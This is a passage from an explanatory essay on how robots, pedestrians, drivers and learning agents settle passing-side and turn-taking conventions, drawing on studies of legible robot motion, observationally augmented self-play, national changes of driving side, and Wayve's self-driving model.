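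Crowding may explain part of this difference. At the busy Asian sites, people more often followed close behind one another, so more of the closest points were in front or behind. The measure also includes overtaking, which weakens the pattern. Someone who keeps left has oncoming people on their right, but if they overtake on the right, the slower walker is on their left. Most of the sites were also university campuses, which are not typical of a whole country.

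Even so, a robot set to keep left throughout Singapore would be more reliable in wide corridors than in narrow ones. Keeping left is still the better default wherever most people do it, but if only 60% do, the robot will guess wrong four times in ten and should adapt more readily to the person in front of it.

In *SoGuDiff*, Schaible, Ji and colleagues (2026) let an operator change which side the robot keeps to without retraining it. Their planner is a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a path by removing a little noise at each step. One of its inputs is a number from −1 (keep left) to +1 (keep right), with 0 for no preference. At each step, the network estimates the noise once from the scene alone and once from the scene plus this number. The planner multiplies the difference by a chosen weight and adds the result to the estimate, which pushes the path towards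 the requested side. Three other inputs control how much distance the robot keeps, how readily it yields and how carefully it avoids splitting up groups.

The robot's passing side was scored from −1, always on the left, to +1, always on the right. Over 500 simulated scenes, the full right-hand setting scored +0.763, neutral scored +0.071 and the full left-hand setting scored −0.705. The half settings scored +0.744 and −0.681, so halving the setting barely weakened the robot's preference for a side. Combining it with other settings weakened the preference more. With all four settings at +1, the score fell to +0.405, so an operator who asks for a robot that keeps right and is also very considerate will get one that keeps right less consistently.

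The simulated pedestrians avoided one another but ignored the robot. In a separate set of random scenes with up to ten of these pedestrians, the planner reached its goal 99% of the time, so a robot can get through a moderate crowd without cooperation. Schaible and colleagues acknowledge that their most cautious settings can still make it freeze in a dense crowd. Because the pedestrians never adjusted to the robot, the scores show that it obeyed the setting but not whether matching the local side made encounters easier. The researchers also ran both settings on a real robot, which passed a person on the left or the right as instructed.

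Somebody still has to choose the setting, though Schaible and colleagues suggest that a future version could choose it based on its surroundings. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues, 2021) mentions a precedent, a robot wheelchair that learned to keep right by watching pedestrians.

Their own survey suggests that such a robot would have to learn more than one side. They showed 116 people in the United States and Canada sketches of a self-driving golf cart in a place such as a shopping mall or an airport, and asked them to imagine being either a pedestrian or a passenger. Respondents clearly preferred the right for passing another person on foot. They showed no significant preference for either side when the cart met a single pedestrian, which fits the weak or absent preference in the experiments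 with robots and boxes in the previous section.

In a corridor where everyone was walking the same way as the cart, the pedestrian group preferred it to drive on the left. The most common reason was the traffic rule that faster vehicles overtake on the left. Some of those who chose the right cited a different traffic rule, that vehicles keep right. When people were walking in both directions, most respondents wanted the cart to follow the people going its way.

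These answers support SA-CADRL's use of separate zones for passing and overtaking, though they are about sketches, and people may act differently with a real cart behind them. In another sketch, a cart was stuck behind a pedestrian who had oncoming people on the left and traffic pylons on the right. Most respondents said that in the pedestrian's place they would move to the right, usually to avoid disturbing the oncoming people and sometimes because a faster vehicle should overtake on the left. A cart overtaking on the right, as SA-CADRL's agents tended to do without the penalty, would drive straight at someone who had just moved out of its way.

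## A robot that shows which side it will take

A person can cope with a robot that passes on the unexpected side if they can tell early enough what it will do. With a shared convention, they know before the robot moves. The robot can also show its choice by how it moves, as people do when they veer slightly to one side while still some metres away.

### Legible motion and predictable motion

Roboticists used to assume that if a robot moved as people expected, its intentions would be clear. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, showed that the two can conflict. Motion is legible if an observer can infer the mover's intention from it quickly and confidently. It is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the intention would expect. With g for the intention and ξ for the motion:

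- Legible motion maximises P(g | ξ), the probability of the intention given the motion.
- Predictable motion maximises P(ξ | g), the probability of the motion given the intention.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, illustrate the conflict with a robot hand that reaches for one of two objects on a table. The predictable path goes straight to the object, but at first the hand could be heading for either. If it swings out on the side away from the other object, the path is less predictable, but an observer can tell sooner which object the robot will pick up. Similarly, people make some effort to write legibly for others but use their usual handwriting in a diary.

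Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities:

P(g | ξ) = P(ξ | g) P(g) / Σ P(ξ | g′) P(g′)

The sum runs over every intention g′ the mover might have. P(g) is the prior, the probability the observer gives to an intention before seeing any movement. In a corridor, the intention that matters is which side the mover will pass on, so a convention about passing sides belongs in the prior. Bastarache, Nielsen and Smith (2023) extended both ideas to passing sides in *On Legible and Predictable Robot Navigation in Multi-Agent Environments*.

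To calculate P(ξ | g), Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers expect efficient motion. Each path has a cost C, such as its length, and its probability is proportional to e^(−C). The observer judges each intention by how much the movement so far would add to the lowest possible cost of carrying it out. If the movement adds 0 for one intention and 0.7 for the other, it is e^0.7, or about 2, times as likely under the first.

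### What a convention does to a signal

Suppose a person thinks, with probability 0.8, that an oncoming robot will pass on the right. The robot is going right, and it makes a movement that would be half as likely if it were going left. The odds on "right" rise from 4:1 to 8:1, so the person's belief rises to 8/9, or about 0.89.

Suppose instead that the robot is going left and makes the mirror image of that movement. The odds on "left" rise from 1:4 to 2:4, which brings the person's belief in "left" to 0.33. They still think "right" is more likely, and may step into the robot's path. To raise belief in "left" to 0.89, the robot needs a movement that is 32 times as likely if it is going left as if it is going right. Because probability falls exponentially with cost, the difference in cost must be five times as large. Five independent cues, each twice as likely under "left", would have the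 same effect.

The stronger the convention, the clearer a robot's cue must be when it intends to go against it. The table shows how many times as likely a cue must be under the robot's true intention as under the alternative to raise a person's belief in the true intention to 0.89.

| Prior belief in "right" | Cue needed to show "right" | Cue needed to show "left" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 5.3 | 12 |
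| 0.8 | 2 | 32 |

The first row may be closest to the truth for robots. The students who met a robot in Japan showed no clear preference for a side, and people who don't habitually take one side with robots may not expect robots to have a usual side either. In that case, the robot needs a fairly strong signal, equally strong for either side.

A robot that goes against a strong convention may need to exaggerate its motion so much that people stop understanding it. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa tested seven versions of a path to one of two goals, ranging from the most predictable to a highly exaggerated one. About 300 people online each watched a video of one version and stopped it when they felt sure of the goal. Raising the limit on exaggeration helped up to 40, but higher limits, up to 320, brought no further gain. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half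 of a path. Those who saw the most exaggerated version were less confident than those who saw the version with a limit of 40, and more inclined to think that the robot was heading for neither goal.

### Five ways to meet a person in a hallway

Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, tested legible motion on people who had to get out of the robot's way, rather than on people watching a video. They used room dividers to build a hallway 2 m wide and 5.8 m long in a laboratory at the University of Michigan. The 45 participants played factory inspectors, walking from end to end to put coloured stickers on an easel, while a wheeled robot came the other way on each walk. Each participant passed the robot six times with each of five controllers (the programs that steer the robot).

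All five controllers worked in the same way. Twenty times a second, the program scored 250 possible paths for the next three seconds on progress, safety and, in four of the controllers, how clearly they showed an intention. The controllers differed in what the robot showed:

- No signal. The robot headed for its goal and avoided collisions.
- Destination. It moved so as to make clear which end of the hallway it was heading for.
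- Fixed side. It signalled a passing side that the program had picked at random beforehand.
- Adaptive side. It estimated from the person's movement which side of the hallway they would take, and signalled the other.
- Social Momentum. It strengthened whichever passing side was already emerging.

Mavrogiannis, Thomason and Knepper introduced the last of these in *Social Momentum* (2018). The name refers to angular momentum, a measure of rotation. As two parties pass each other, they turn about the point midway between them, in one direction if they pass on the right and in the other if they pass on the left. The sign of their angular momentum therefore gives the side, and its size indicates how firmly they have committed to it. In terms of Bayes' rule, the sign replaces the intention g, and the size replaces the observer's confidence in it.

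Suppose the person is d metres ahead and x metres to the robot's left, the gap between them is closing at speed v, and the robot is moving to its right at speed u. If each has a mass of 1, the size of their angular momentum is ½(xv + du). Because u is multiplied by the distance d, a sidestep at 0.1 m/s adds 0.2 when the person is 4 m away but only 0.05 at 1 m. A robot rewarded for larger angular momentum therefore gains most by moving aside early. In the hallway, the Social Momentum robot made the earliest and widest swerves.

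This robot has no built-in preference for either side. If the person drifts to the right, it reinforces a pass on the right, so it picks up the local convention from the people it meets. Unlike the robots in the previous section, it should follow people to the left in Osaka without retraining or a change of settings.

Participants rated the robot's competence and their own discomfort from 1 to 9 after each trial. Goyal and colleagues also used the recorded paths to measure how early each encounter was settled, meaning how long before their closest point the robot and the participant were on course to pass with at least 0.8 m between their centres. The last column gives the robot's share of the work of avoiding a collision.

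| Controller | Competence | Discomfort | Settled before passing (seconds) | Robot's share of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 | 0.23 |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 | 0.19 |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| No signal | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The two controllers that adapted to the person scored significantly higher for competence than the other three. People also walked more smoothly, with a lower average acceleration, when the robot signalled a side in any of the three ways than when it signalled its destination or gave no signal.

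The destination robot did badly because it was designed to show where it was going rather than which side it would take. Anyone who sees a robot coming down a hallway already knows which end it is heading for. A straight path is both the most predictable and the most legible way to reach that end, so the reward for legibility kept the robot going straight. One participant complained that it "took the same path I was moving".

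Participants reported no clear difference in how quickly they could tell where the robot wanted to go. The wording may explain this, since "where" suggests a destination, which was always obvious. But the result leaves only indirect evidence that people read the robot's signals. A robot that moves aside early also makes room, so the predicted gap grows whether or not the person understands the signal. The robot did a larger share of the avoiding, which suggests that some of the benefit came from this extra room. A robot cannot easily signal without also making room, because it signals by moving aside.

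### The side that people settled on

Across all five controllers, 69% of encounters ended in a pass on one particular side, far more than chance would produce. Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign of a convention. Encounters followed it most often with the two robots that did worst, the destination robot (81%) and the robot that gave no signal (76%). Neither robot showed a side, so the person had to choose and usually chose the conventional one.

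The fixed-side robot broke with the convention in about half of its encounters, as expected of a random choice. Even so, its encounters were settled nearly a second earlier than those of the robot with no signal, and people walked more smoothly beside it. If each controller had the same number of encounters, the overall figure of 69% implies that the two adaptive robots also followed the convention about 69% of the time on average. That is less often than the robot with no signal, but people thought the adaptive robots were more competent than that robot.

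A robot can end up on the conventional side most of the time and still be awkward to meet. A convention saves effort when both parties act on it early. When the robots didn't signal a side, the person had to apply the rule for both and did so at the last moment.

The result does not show that a robot can ignore the convention without any disadvantage, because none of the five robots always signalled the conventional side. A robot trained with a penalty for the wrong side would do so, and by the calculation above it should need a weaker signal than one that picks a side at random. A first test would be to compare the fixed-side encounters on the conventional side with those on the other side, since the same controller produced both.

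The ratings also give some evidence that choosing the side at random had a drawback. The fixed-side robot scored no higher for competence than the robot with no signal, and people found it significantly less comfortable than the adaptive-side robot. Participants complained that it did not adapt to them. Since most people prefer the conventional side, a robot that adapts to them will usually follow the convention, so the study cannot separate the value of adapting from the value of the convention. Goyal and colleagues suggest varying legibility and the norm independently. The two may also affect each other. In *Overlapping Social Navigation Principles*, Ikeda, Higger and colleagues propose a framework in which the strength of social norms, perceived safety and legibility each depends on which of the others are present.

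The robot's low speed also made it easier to depart from the convention. The robot never went faster than 0.33 m/s, while people walked at about 1.1 m/s, so they took about four seconds to meet from opposite ends of the hallway. If the robot had moved at walking pace, they would have met in about two-thirds of that time. Faster robots also make people less comfortable. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) had 32 people meet a robot head-on in a wider hallway. Average comfort was 4.04 out of 5 when the robot drove at 1.4 m/s and 3.56 at 2.8 m/s.

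The participants came from university mailing lists, were 22 years old on average and knew more than most people about robots. Older people, or people who have never met a robot, may find its movements harder to read and rely more on the convention. Each participant also met the robot alone. In a busy corridor, a swerve that shows one person which side the robot will take may put it in front of somebody else, and a robot that chose sides at random would keep cutting across the lanes that people form partly because they prefer the same side.

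### People who are looking at their phones

A signal only works on someone who notices it. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by a number λ in the formula that the robot uses to estimate a person's belief:

P(g | ξ) = e^(−C(ξ, g)/λ) / Σ e^(−C(ξ, g′)/λ)

C(ξ, g) is the cost of reaching the intended goal g given the movement ξ. When λ is small, the person is almost certain of the intention that best fits the movement. When λ is very large, they consider every intention equally likely.

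The formula has no prior, so it treats both sides as equally likely. If the convention is added as a prior, a person who notices no cue would still believe "right" with probability 0.8. Doubling λ reduces each cue's likelihood ratio to its square root. For the robot going right in the earlier example, belief in the correct side falls only from 0.89 to 0.85. For the robot going left, the likelihood ratio falls from 32 to 5.7, and belief in the correct side falls from 0.89 to 0.59. In theory, distraction should do the most harm to robots that go against the convention.

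In a second study, Goyal and colleagues had 45 new participants do the same task while listening to a spoken passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. They tested the adaptive-side, Social Momentum and no-signal controllers. The distracted participants walked more slowly than those in the first study (0.96 m/s compared with 1.11 m/s) and rated the task as more mentally demanding (8.6 compared with 4.1, on a scale up to 21).

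Their ratings of the robots no longer differed significantly, but their movements did. Encounters were settled 2.35 seconds before passing with Social Momentum, 1.78 with the adaptive side and 0.81 with no signal. People also accelerated significantly less on average with Social Momentum than with no signal. In an exploratory analysis, the reduction was 0.12 m/s² for people who walked fairly slowly and 0.25 m/s² for those who walked fairly fast, but the overall test for an effect of speed was not significant.

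The researchers had expected legible motion to help more when people were distracted, but it helped about as much as when they were not. They suggest that distracted people may respond to movement at the edge of their vision without thinking about what it means. The early sidestep could also have helped simply by making room. The disagreement between the ratings and the movements is less surprising. *Metrics vs Surveys* (Trepella, Martini and colleagues, 2025) compared measurements from 24 recorded robot runs with the judgements of 70 people, and found that the measurements did not capture important parts of what people cared about.

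Neither of the legible robots in the second study set out to take a side regardless of the person. Distraction should matter most when a robot insists on the unconventional side and the person is barely looking, but this case is still untested.

### When people form a standing convention

Two parties have less need of a convention if they can settle each encounter as it comes. Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, studied when people form one anyway. They recruited 284 pairs online for a game about two former partners who want coffee at the same time. One café is better, but if both go to the same one, neither enjoys it. Each player steered an on-screen marker towards one of two targets. One target paid 1 cent, and the other paid 2 cents in the low-stakes version or 4 cents in the high-stakes version. If both players ended up at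 the same target, neither was paid.

In half the conditions, players could change direction at any time, so they could watch each other and give way. In the other half, both players chose in secret and could not change course. Each pair played 50 or 60 rounds, long enough to form a convention. They could take turns at the better target, or one could always go to the top and the other to the bottom, since the program placed the better target at random each round.

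Players who could adjust clashed less and earned 84% of the possible money at either level of stakes, compared with about 70% for those who could not adjust. But their play was much more regular when the stakes were high. Hawkins and Goldstone measured how hard each round's outcome was to predict from earlier rounds, with lower scores for more regular play. Pairs who could adjust scored 0.71 at low stakes and 0.56 at high stakes, while pairs who could not scored about the same at both, 0.61 and 0.62.

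When little was at stake, the pairs who could see each other mostly adjusted to each other round by round instead of relying on a convention. With more at stake, they held out longer against each other in the early rounds, but being able to adjust helped them settle on a convention. As a result, by a third of the way through they had less conflict than the low-stakes pairs.

In the game, unlike in a corridor, one target was better than the other, so raising the stakes gave players more to compete for as well as more to lose. Players also had the same partner throughout, whereas people in a corridor mostly meet strangers and already prefer one side. Hawkins and Goldstone use pedestrians in a busy marketplace as an example of people who adjust without any convention. But the evidence from Bordeaux and Osaka suggests that pedestrians start from a shared side preference and depart from it when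 the other person's movement calls for it.

When a slow robot meets a person in an open hallway, the situation is similar to the low-stakes game in which players can adjust. A mistake causes a moment's awkwardness, and both have time to correct it, so the robot can take the less usual side if it shows this early. At a blind corner the robot can't do this, because both have already chosen a side by the time the person can see its signal.

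## Driving on the left or the right

Two cars approaching each other, each at 90 km/h, close a gap of 100 m in two seconds. Neither driver has time to signal a side and check that the other has understood, so both keep to the side that everyone around them already uses. Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, imagines that without such a convention, drivers would have to get out and negotiate whenever two vehicles met.

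### How countries settled on a side

Young explains conventions as the product of many precedents that accumulate partly by chance, and uses the history of driving sides in Europe as an example. In Russia, the custom came before the law. According to AARoads Wiki's *Left- and right-hand traffic*, a Danish envoy noticed in 1709 that Russian traffic usually passed on the right, but Empress Elizabeth did not require this until 1752.

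A traffic law may have little effect if custom doesn't support it. Outside the Beltway's *Why We Drive on the Right* mentions evidence of a keep-right law in Paris from 1794, and calls Napoleon a major influence on which side people use. But Wikipedia's *Left- and right-hand traffic* quotes a writer named Planta, who found after Napoleon's time that Paris coachmen had no fixed rule and jostled past one another on either side. Even within one country, practice could differ. Most of the Netherlands kept right, but Rotterdam did not until 1917. Wikipedia says the city drove on the left before then, while AARoads Wiki says it had no fixed rule.

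Once a side has a large majority, chance alone is unlikely to overturn it. Suppose everyone means to keep left but takes the wrong side by mistake 5% of the time, and each driver follows the majority of the last five encounters they remember. A driver will remember a majority on the right about once in 860 cases. If drivers remember 15 encounters, this happens about once in 5.5 million cases. Even then, only one driver is misled, and the next few encounters will probably correct the mistake.

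Several European countries did change sides, though, mostly from left to right. An older version of the Wikipedia article *Right- and left-hand traffic* lists Portugal early in the twentieth century, Austria and Czechoslovakia under German occupation at the end of the 1930s, then Hungary, and Sweden in 1967. Austria had begun earlier, province by province. According to Wikipedia's *Left- and right-hand traffic*, Vorarlberg changed in 1921, North Tyrol in 1930, and Carinthia and East Tyrol in 1935, while the remaining provinces kept left until 1938. For 17 years, the correct side depended on the province. This can work because drivers only need to keep to the same side as the drivers they meet.

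Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967. Even if the whole country would be better off on the right, no driver could have switched safely alone, because they would have met oncoming cars head-on. Letting people switch when they liked would also have been dangerous, because neither side is safe when half the drivers use each.

A fixed date solves this problem, since each driver can expect all the others to change at the same moment. Lewis thought the highway patrol made no important difference to drivers who already had a convention. A government matters much more during a changeover, when all the precedents are for the old side and drivers can predict what others will do only from a public announcement.

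Changing sides is also expensive, which is why few countries have moved from left to right, according to the research institute IIASA. The change can still be worthwhile. Samoa moved to the left so that people could buy cheap used cars from Australia and New Zealand. The left suited Samoa better, but the choice was still arbitrary, since driving on the right had worked too.

A self-driving car that enters a country can't change which side of the road people drive on, just as a single Swedish driver couldn't in 1966, the year before Sweden switched from left to right. The car has to find out which side people use.

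### Twenty observations

A designer can program a car to drive on the correct side of the road. But the car must also follow many other conventions, some of which its designers may not have noticed, so researchers have looked for ways for cars and other AI agents to learn conventions by watching people. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) proposed an early method for doing this with very little data. It first shows how self-play goes wrong without any such data.

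In Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game, ten agents move around a grid of roads. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions or stand still. It sees the direction and distance of its goal and any agents nearby. It earns 1 point for reaching a goal and then receives a new one. It loses 5 points for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. When the full collision penalty applied from the start, agents learned never to move, so the researchers raised it gradually over the first 400,000 of 800,000 episodes.

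The researchers repeated the training 20 times. In some runs all the agents learned to drive on the left, and in others all learned to drive on the right, although the reward didn't favor either side. Each group did well on its own. When they put one agent from a left-driving run among nine from a right-driving run, or the reverse, that agent scored much lower.

The proposed remedy, observationally augmented self-play, gives the agent a few observations of the group it is going to join. Each observation is a pair (s, a), where s is the state, or what a member of the group saw, and a is the action that member took. The agent still trains by self-play in a simulator, but each agent i now minimises

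L_i = L_i^PG − λ Σ log π_i(s, a)

The first term is the negative of the agent's estimated reward, so making it smaller means earning more. In the second, π_i(s, a) is the probability that the agent's policy gives to the observed action, and the sum runs over the observed pairs. The weight λ was 1 in the experiments. (Lerer and Peysakhovich print a plus sign before λ, but the method they describe needs a minus, since a plus would reward the agent for disagreeing with the data.)

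Suppose an observed driver on a straight road keeps right. If a policy gives this action a probability of 0.9, the observation adds −log 0.9, or about 0.1, to the loss. For a policy that drives on the left and gives the action a probability of only 0.05, it adds about 3. The reward term is the same whether a group keeps left or right, so a small difference in the second term can determine which convention has the lower loss.

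Twenty observations, two for each of the ten agents, were enough to steer training to the group's convention, whether left or right. Although the resulting agent had never trained with the group, it received nearly as much reward there as an agent that had. Behavioural cloning on the same 20 observations produced an agent that drove poorly.

The clone has to learn everything from the observations, including how to reach a goal, when to stop, how to avoid a collision and which side to use. With the augmented method, an agent learns most of this from reward in the simulator and needs the observations only to choose between two ways of driving that work equally well. One clear observation could in principle be enough for that, but many observations don't help because an agent that is alone on the road or waiting at a junction may do the same thing under both conventions.

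The side penalty that Chen and colleagues used requires the designer to know which side is the local convention. Observationally augmented self-play doesn't, but it needs a new training run for every group with a different convention.

### Why a few observations can be enough

Lerer and Peysakhovich also proved a theorem about a simpler learning process for two players, in which they take turns switching to the best response to the other's current policy. Where the process ends depends on where it starts. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting policies that lead to it. In the population model from the first section, every starting share of right-keepers above 0.5 is in the basin of "everyone keeps right".

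In the theorem, learning starts from a randomly chosen policy. Wherever the data contain an observed action, the learner substitutes it for the policy's action, and then the best responses begin. The observations affect only the starting point, so they can't create new equilibria.

For example, suppose a road system has straights, bends and junctions, and a driver does best by keeping everywhere to the side that the other driver uses in at least two of these three places. Of the eight possible starting policies, the four with "right" in at least two places lead to everyone keeping right. If the learner observes somebody keeping right on a bend, its policy for bends is fixed as "right". Six of the eight starting policies then lead to everyone keeping right, because they have "right" for at least one of the other two places. If the learner also observes somebody keeping right on a straight,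 all eight starting policies lead to everyone keeping right.

The theorem holds if best responses always converge and the game has a property that Lerer and Peysakhovich call Markov strategic complements, meaning that when one player's policy moves closer to a convention, the other player's best response moves closer too, or at least no further away. A new policy counts as closer only if, in every state, it does either what the old one did or what the convention requires.

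Under these conditions, observations of a convention never shrink its basin, and an observation in at least one state enlarges it. The first part of the proof starts with a policy that already leads to the convention and replaces some of its actions with conventional ones. Each best response is then at least as close to the convention as it would have been without the replacements, so the process still ends there. The second part starts with a policy that leads somewhere else and replaces its actions one state at a time until it matches the convention. At some step the policy enters the basin, and an observation of the state changed at that step would have been enough to bring in the policy from just before it.

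This guarantee is modest because it doesn't cover how much larger the basin becomes, and an observation of the wrong state may not help at all. The condition can also fail if following part of a convention is worse than following none of it, because a partner who has adopted only part might give others a reason to abandon the rest.

The theorem also does not cover the neural networks in the traffic game, because changing a network's behaviour in one state also changes it in others. The practical method therefore keeps the observations in the loss throughout training instead of using them only at the start. But this can create false equilibria. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and score a point for every other agent who makes the same choice. If the data force one agent to choose A, the other four can settle on B. Each of the four scores 3 and would score only 1 by switching. Reducing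 λ to zero over time prevents this, although a constant λ did not cause the problem in the experiments.

### Languages and stag hunts

The same method worked in two other games. In one, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go there. The pair can assign symbols to the landmarks in at least 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways, and agents from separate training runs could not understand each other. Cloning was enough to train a new speaker, who only has to learn which symbol goes with which landmark. Cloning failed badly for the listener, who must also learn to move, but observationally augmented self-play did well with relatively few observations.

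The other game was a stag hunt, in which two agents on an 8-by-8 grid could collect plants worth 1 each or catch a stag worth 5 to each agent. They caught the stag only if they stepped on it at the same moment. Early in training, an agent's partner rarely joined it at the stag, so hunting brought little reward, and ordinary self-play did not find the hunting convention in any run. The researchers had to alter the rewards to train partners that hunted. New agents given a moderate number of observations of these partners often learned to hunt too, and earned more than two agents trained together by ordinary self-play.

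Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, but two agents who hunt are better off than two who gather. In traffic, observations helped agents choose between equally good conventions, while in the stag hunt, observations helped them reach a better convention that they would not have found by themselves.

### What the method takes for granted

Observationally augmented self-play assumes that the group already plays an equilibrium and will keep playing it. Real groups are less consistent, but this may not matter much for choosing a side. If 80% of people keep right and the agent sees 20 of them pass somebody, fewer than 1 in 1,000 such samples will have a majority keeping left. Self-play should then turn the mix into a consistent habit, whereas an agent that only imitated what it saw would copy the mix.

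A more serious problem arises if the simulator leaves out something people care about, so that their behavior fits no equilibrium of the simulated game. The method then pulls the agent towards the nearest equilibrium the simulator does contain. The experiments did not test this case, because all the groups were trained programs that played the game exactly as the simulator defined it.

The method also assumes that everyone wants to coordinate and cares little about how. That is true of choosing which side to drive on, but not of every decision on the road. When two drivers reach a narrow gap together, each would rather go first. Lerer and Peysakhovich left such partly conflicting interests to future work.

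### Watching what people do without knowing why

Each observation has to include the state as well as the action. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2020) points out that the state is hard to record for a human driver. It might include the view in the mirror and how much else the driver has to think about. But a French driver arriving in England only needs to see that the English stay on the left whatever else is happening.

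The method therefore adds a third term to the loss, based on actions recorded without their states. A second neural network, the adversary, learns to distinguish the group's actions from the agent's, and the agent's loss falls when the adversary mistakes its actions for the group's. This trains the agent to use each action about as often as the group does.

Knowing how often the group uses each action can rule out many policies. With four equally common states and two actions, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible policies. If the group uses each action half the time, six policies fit. If it uses one action three-quarters of the time, four fit, and if it always uses the same action, only one does. In general, with S equally common states and a share p_k for each action k, the number of policies that fit is S! divided by the product of (p_k S)! over all actions.

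The driving side is the easiest case if the record shows which side of the road people drive on, because "always on the left" fits only one policy. A record of steering movements would be almost useless, since drivers turn the wheel left and right about equally often whichever side they drive on. Even a policy that matches the recorded frequencies perfectly can mix up situations, so the method still needs a few complete observations.

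Tucker and colleagues did not test the method on driving. In one of their three tests, a speaker guided a partner to a hidden target, and the agent received 4,096 of the speaker's messages without the states that had prompted them. With one or no complete observations, which pair a message with its state, the agent could not tell which message belonged to which state. With two, three or four, it did significantly better than agents trained by cloning or by observationally augmented self-play. In each of the three tests, the agent matched the other methods at some number of complete observations when they had twice as many.

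However, too small a sample of actions can do harm. If the record contains only one action, the adversary pushes the agent to do nothing else. Tucker and colleagues also mention the risk that someone could use a well-trained adversary to single out people who don't behave like the majority.

### A car that changed sides

Wayve, a British company, trains a neural network to drive using large amounts of recorded driving, without detailed maps or separate rules for each region. Its first model learned to keep left from recordings of drivers on British roads, so nobody had to program that rule. In October 2024 the company expanded to the United States, where drivers keep right.

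On 10 March 2025, Wayve released figures from its move to the US (Burnett, 2025, *AV firm Wayve shares findings from generalised AI US testing*). According to the company's announcement, reprinted by Automotive World as *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, Wayve collected 500 hours of additional US data over eight weeks. With this data, the model was approaching its British level of performance in cities and on highways.

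EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* gives more detail from the company's charts. The model did poorly at first, when it had no American data. Its performance improved fivefold after 100 hours of data and 40-fold after another 400. The article doesn't define performance or make clear whether the 40-fold gain is measured from the start or from the 100-hour mark.

These figures show that a model trained on one side of the road can learn to drive on the other without starting again. They don't show how much of the 500 hours it needed to learn the change of side, because it also had to learn American signs, four-way stops, right turns at a red light, merging from short on-ramps and left turns across oncoming traffic. Some of these follow from the change of side, such as the left turns, since drivers in Britain cross oncoming traffic when they turn right. Others, such as four-way stops, are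 unrelated to it.

Identifying the side should take almost no data. Suppose that 999 drivers in 1,000 keep to the local side and that a newcomer starts out thinking left and right are equally likely. One oncoming car raises the odds on the correct side to 999 to 1, and a second raises them to nearly a million to 1. If a car meets another every ten seconds, 500 hours contain 180,000 encounters. A network doesn't learn the way this newcomer does, and it also has to adjust many behaviors that depend on the side, such as where to look before turning, but 500 hours is probably far more than it needs to learn the side alone.

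Two other results from Wayve support the same conclusion, though neither isolates the effect of the driving side. Adapting the model to a new type of vehicle took 100 hours of data for an eightfold improvement, so adaptation can take a lot of driving even when the side stays the same. When Wayve tested a model trained on British and American data in Germany, its initial performance was three times as good as it had been in the United States. The model had already learned to drive on the right, as Germans do, but it had also seen more varied roads, and Wayve credits that variety for the result.

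A cleaner experiment would mirror British recordings so that the traffic appears on the right, as Chen and colleagues mirrored their robot's practice paths. Only the side would change, apart from details such as reversed writing on signs, so the researchers could measure how many hours of mirrored driving the model needed. They should also count mistakes about the side separately, because a car could score well overall by driving well in traffic but still take the wrong side when it turns onto an empty road with no other cars to follow.

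### Five hundred cities, and London

The model later handled both left- and right-hand traffic without retraining between countries. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) covers the first 90 cities of a tour of Europe, North America and Asia. A single model drove on the left in London and Yokohama and on the right in Switzerland and Montana. It must get the side from its surroundings or its location, but the company does not explain which cues it uses.

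Wayve's own cars had already collected data in London and Tokyo, where people drive on the left, and in the San Francisco Bay Area and Stuttgart, where they drive on the right, so the tour did not test whether the model could learn an unfamiliar side. The company had no data from about 13 of the 90 cities (14%), where the model drove on new streets under a familiar convention. People supervised all of the driving, which totaled more than 10,000 hours. By February 2026 the total had passed 500 cities, according to a Wayve announcement published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan.

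On 3 September 2026, Wayve and Uber began carrying paying passengers in London. The service started with 15 cars, each with a safety driver, and Wayve (2026) says rides are available anywhere in the city except the airports. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Transport for London licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, which by law need a licensed driver who is ready to take over and remains responsible for the journey. A permit scheme that allows trials without a driver opened in May, but by early September no operator in London had completed its first stage.

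Keeping left is one of the easier things for a driverless car to learn in London. Many streets have room for only one vehicle at a time, so when two cars meet, one has to stop or reverse even if both keep left. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026) describes drivers as using an unspoken language to work out who gives way.

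## Standing in a queue

When two people reach a ticket counter together, one has to go first and the other has to wait, as when two drivers meet on a narrow London street. Two walkers who meet in a corridor can both follow the instruction "keep right", but at the counter neither "go first" nor "wait" works if both people follow it.

Suppose that going first is worth 2 and going second is worth 1. If both step forward, they argue, and if both hold back, neither buys a ticket, so both get 0:

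| | Second person steps forward | Second person waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First person steps forward** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **First person waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

When two people must decide who goes first, either order is an equilibrium. They prefer different orders, as in the telephone game where the caller pays, but each would rather go second than be stuck.

If nothing distinguishes the two people, they can only choose at random. When each steps forward with probability 2/3, stepping forward and waiting both have an average payoff of 2/3, so neither person gains by changing. But they make the same choice five times in nine, and their average payoff is less than the 1 that a person gets by going second.

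### Who was there first

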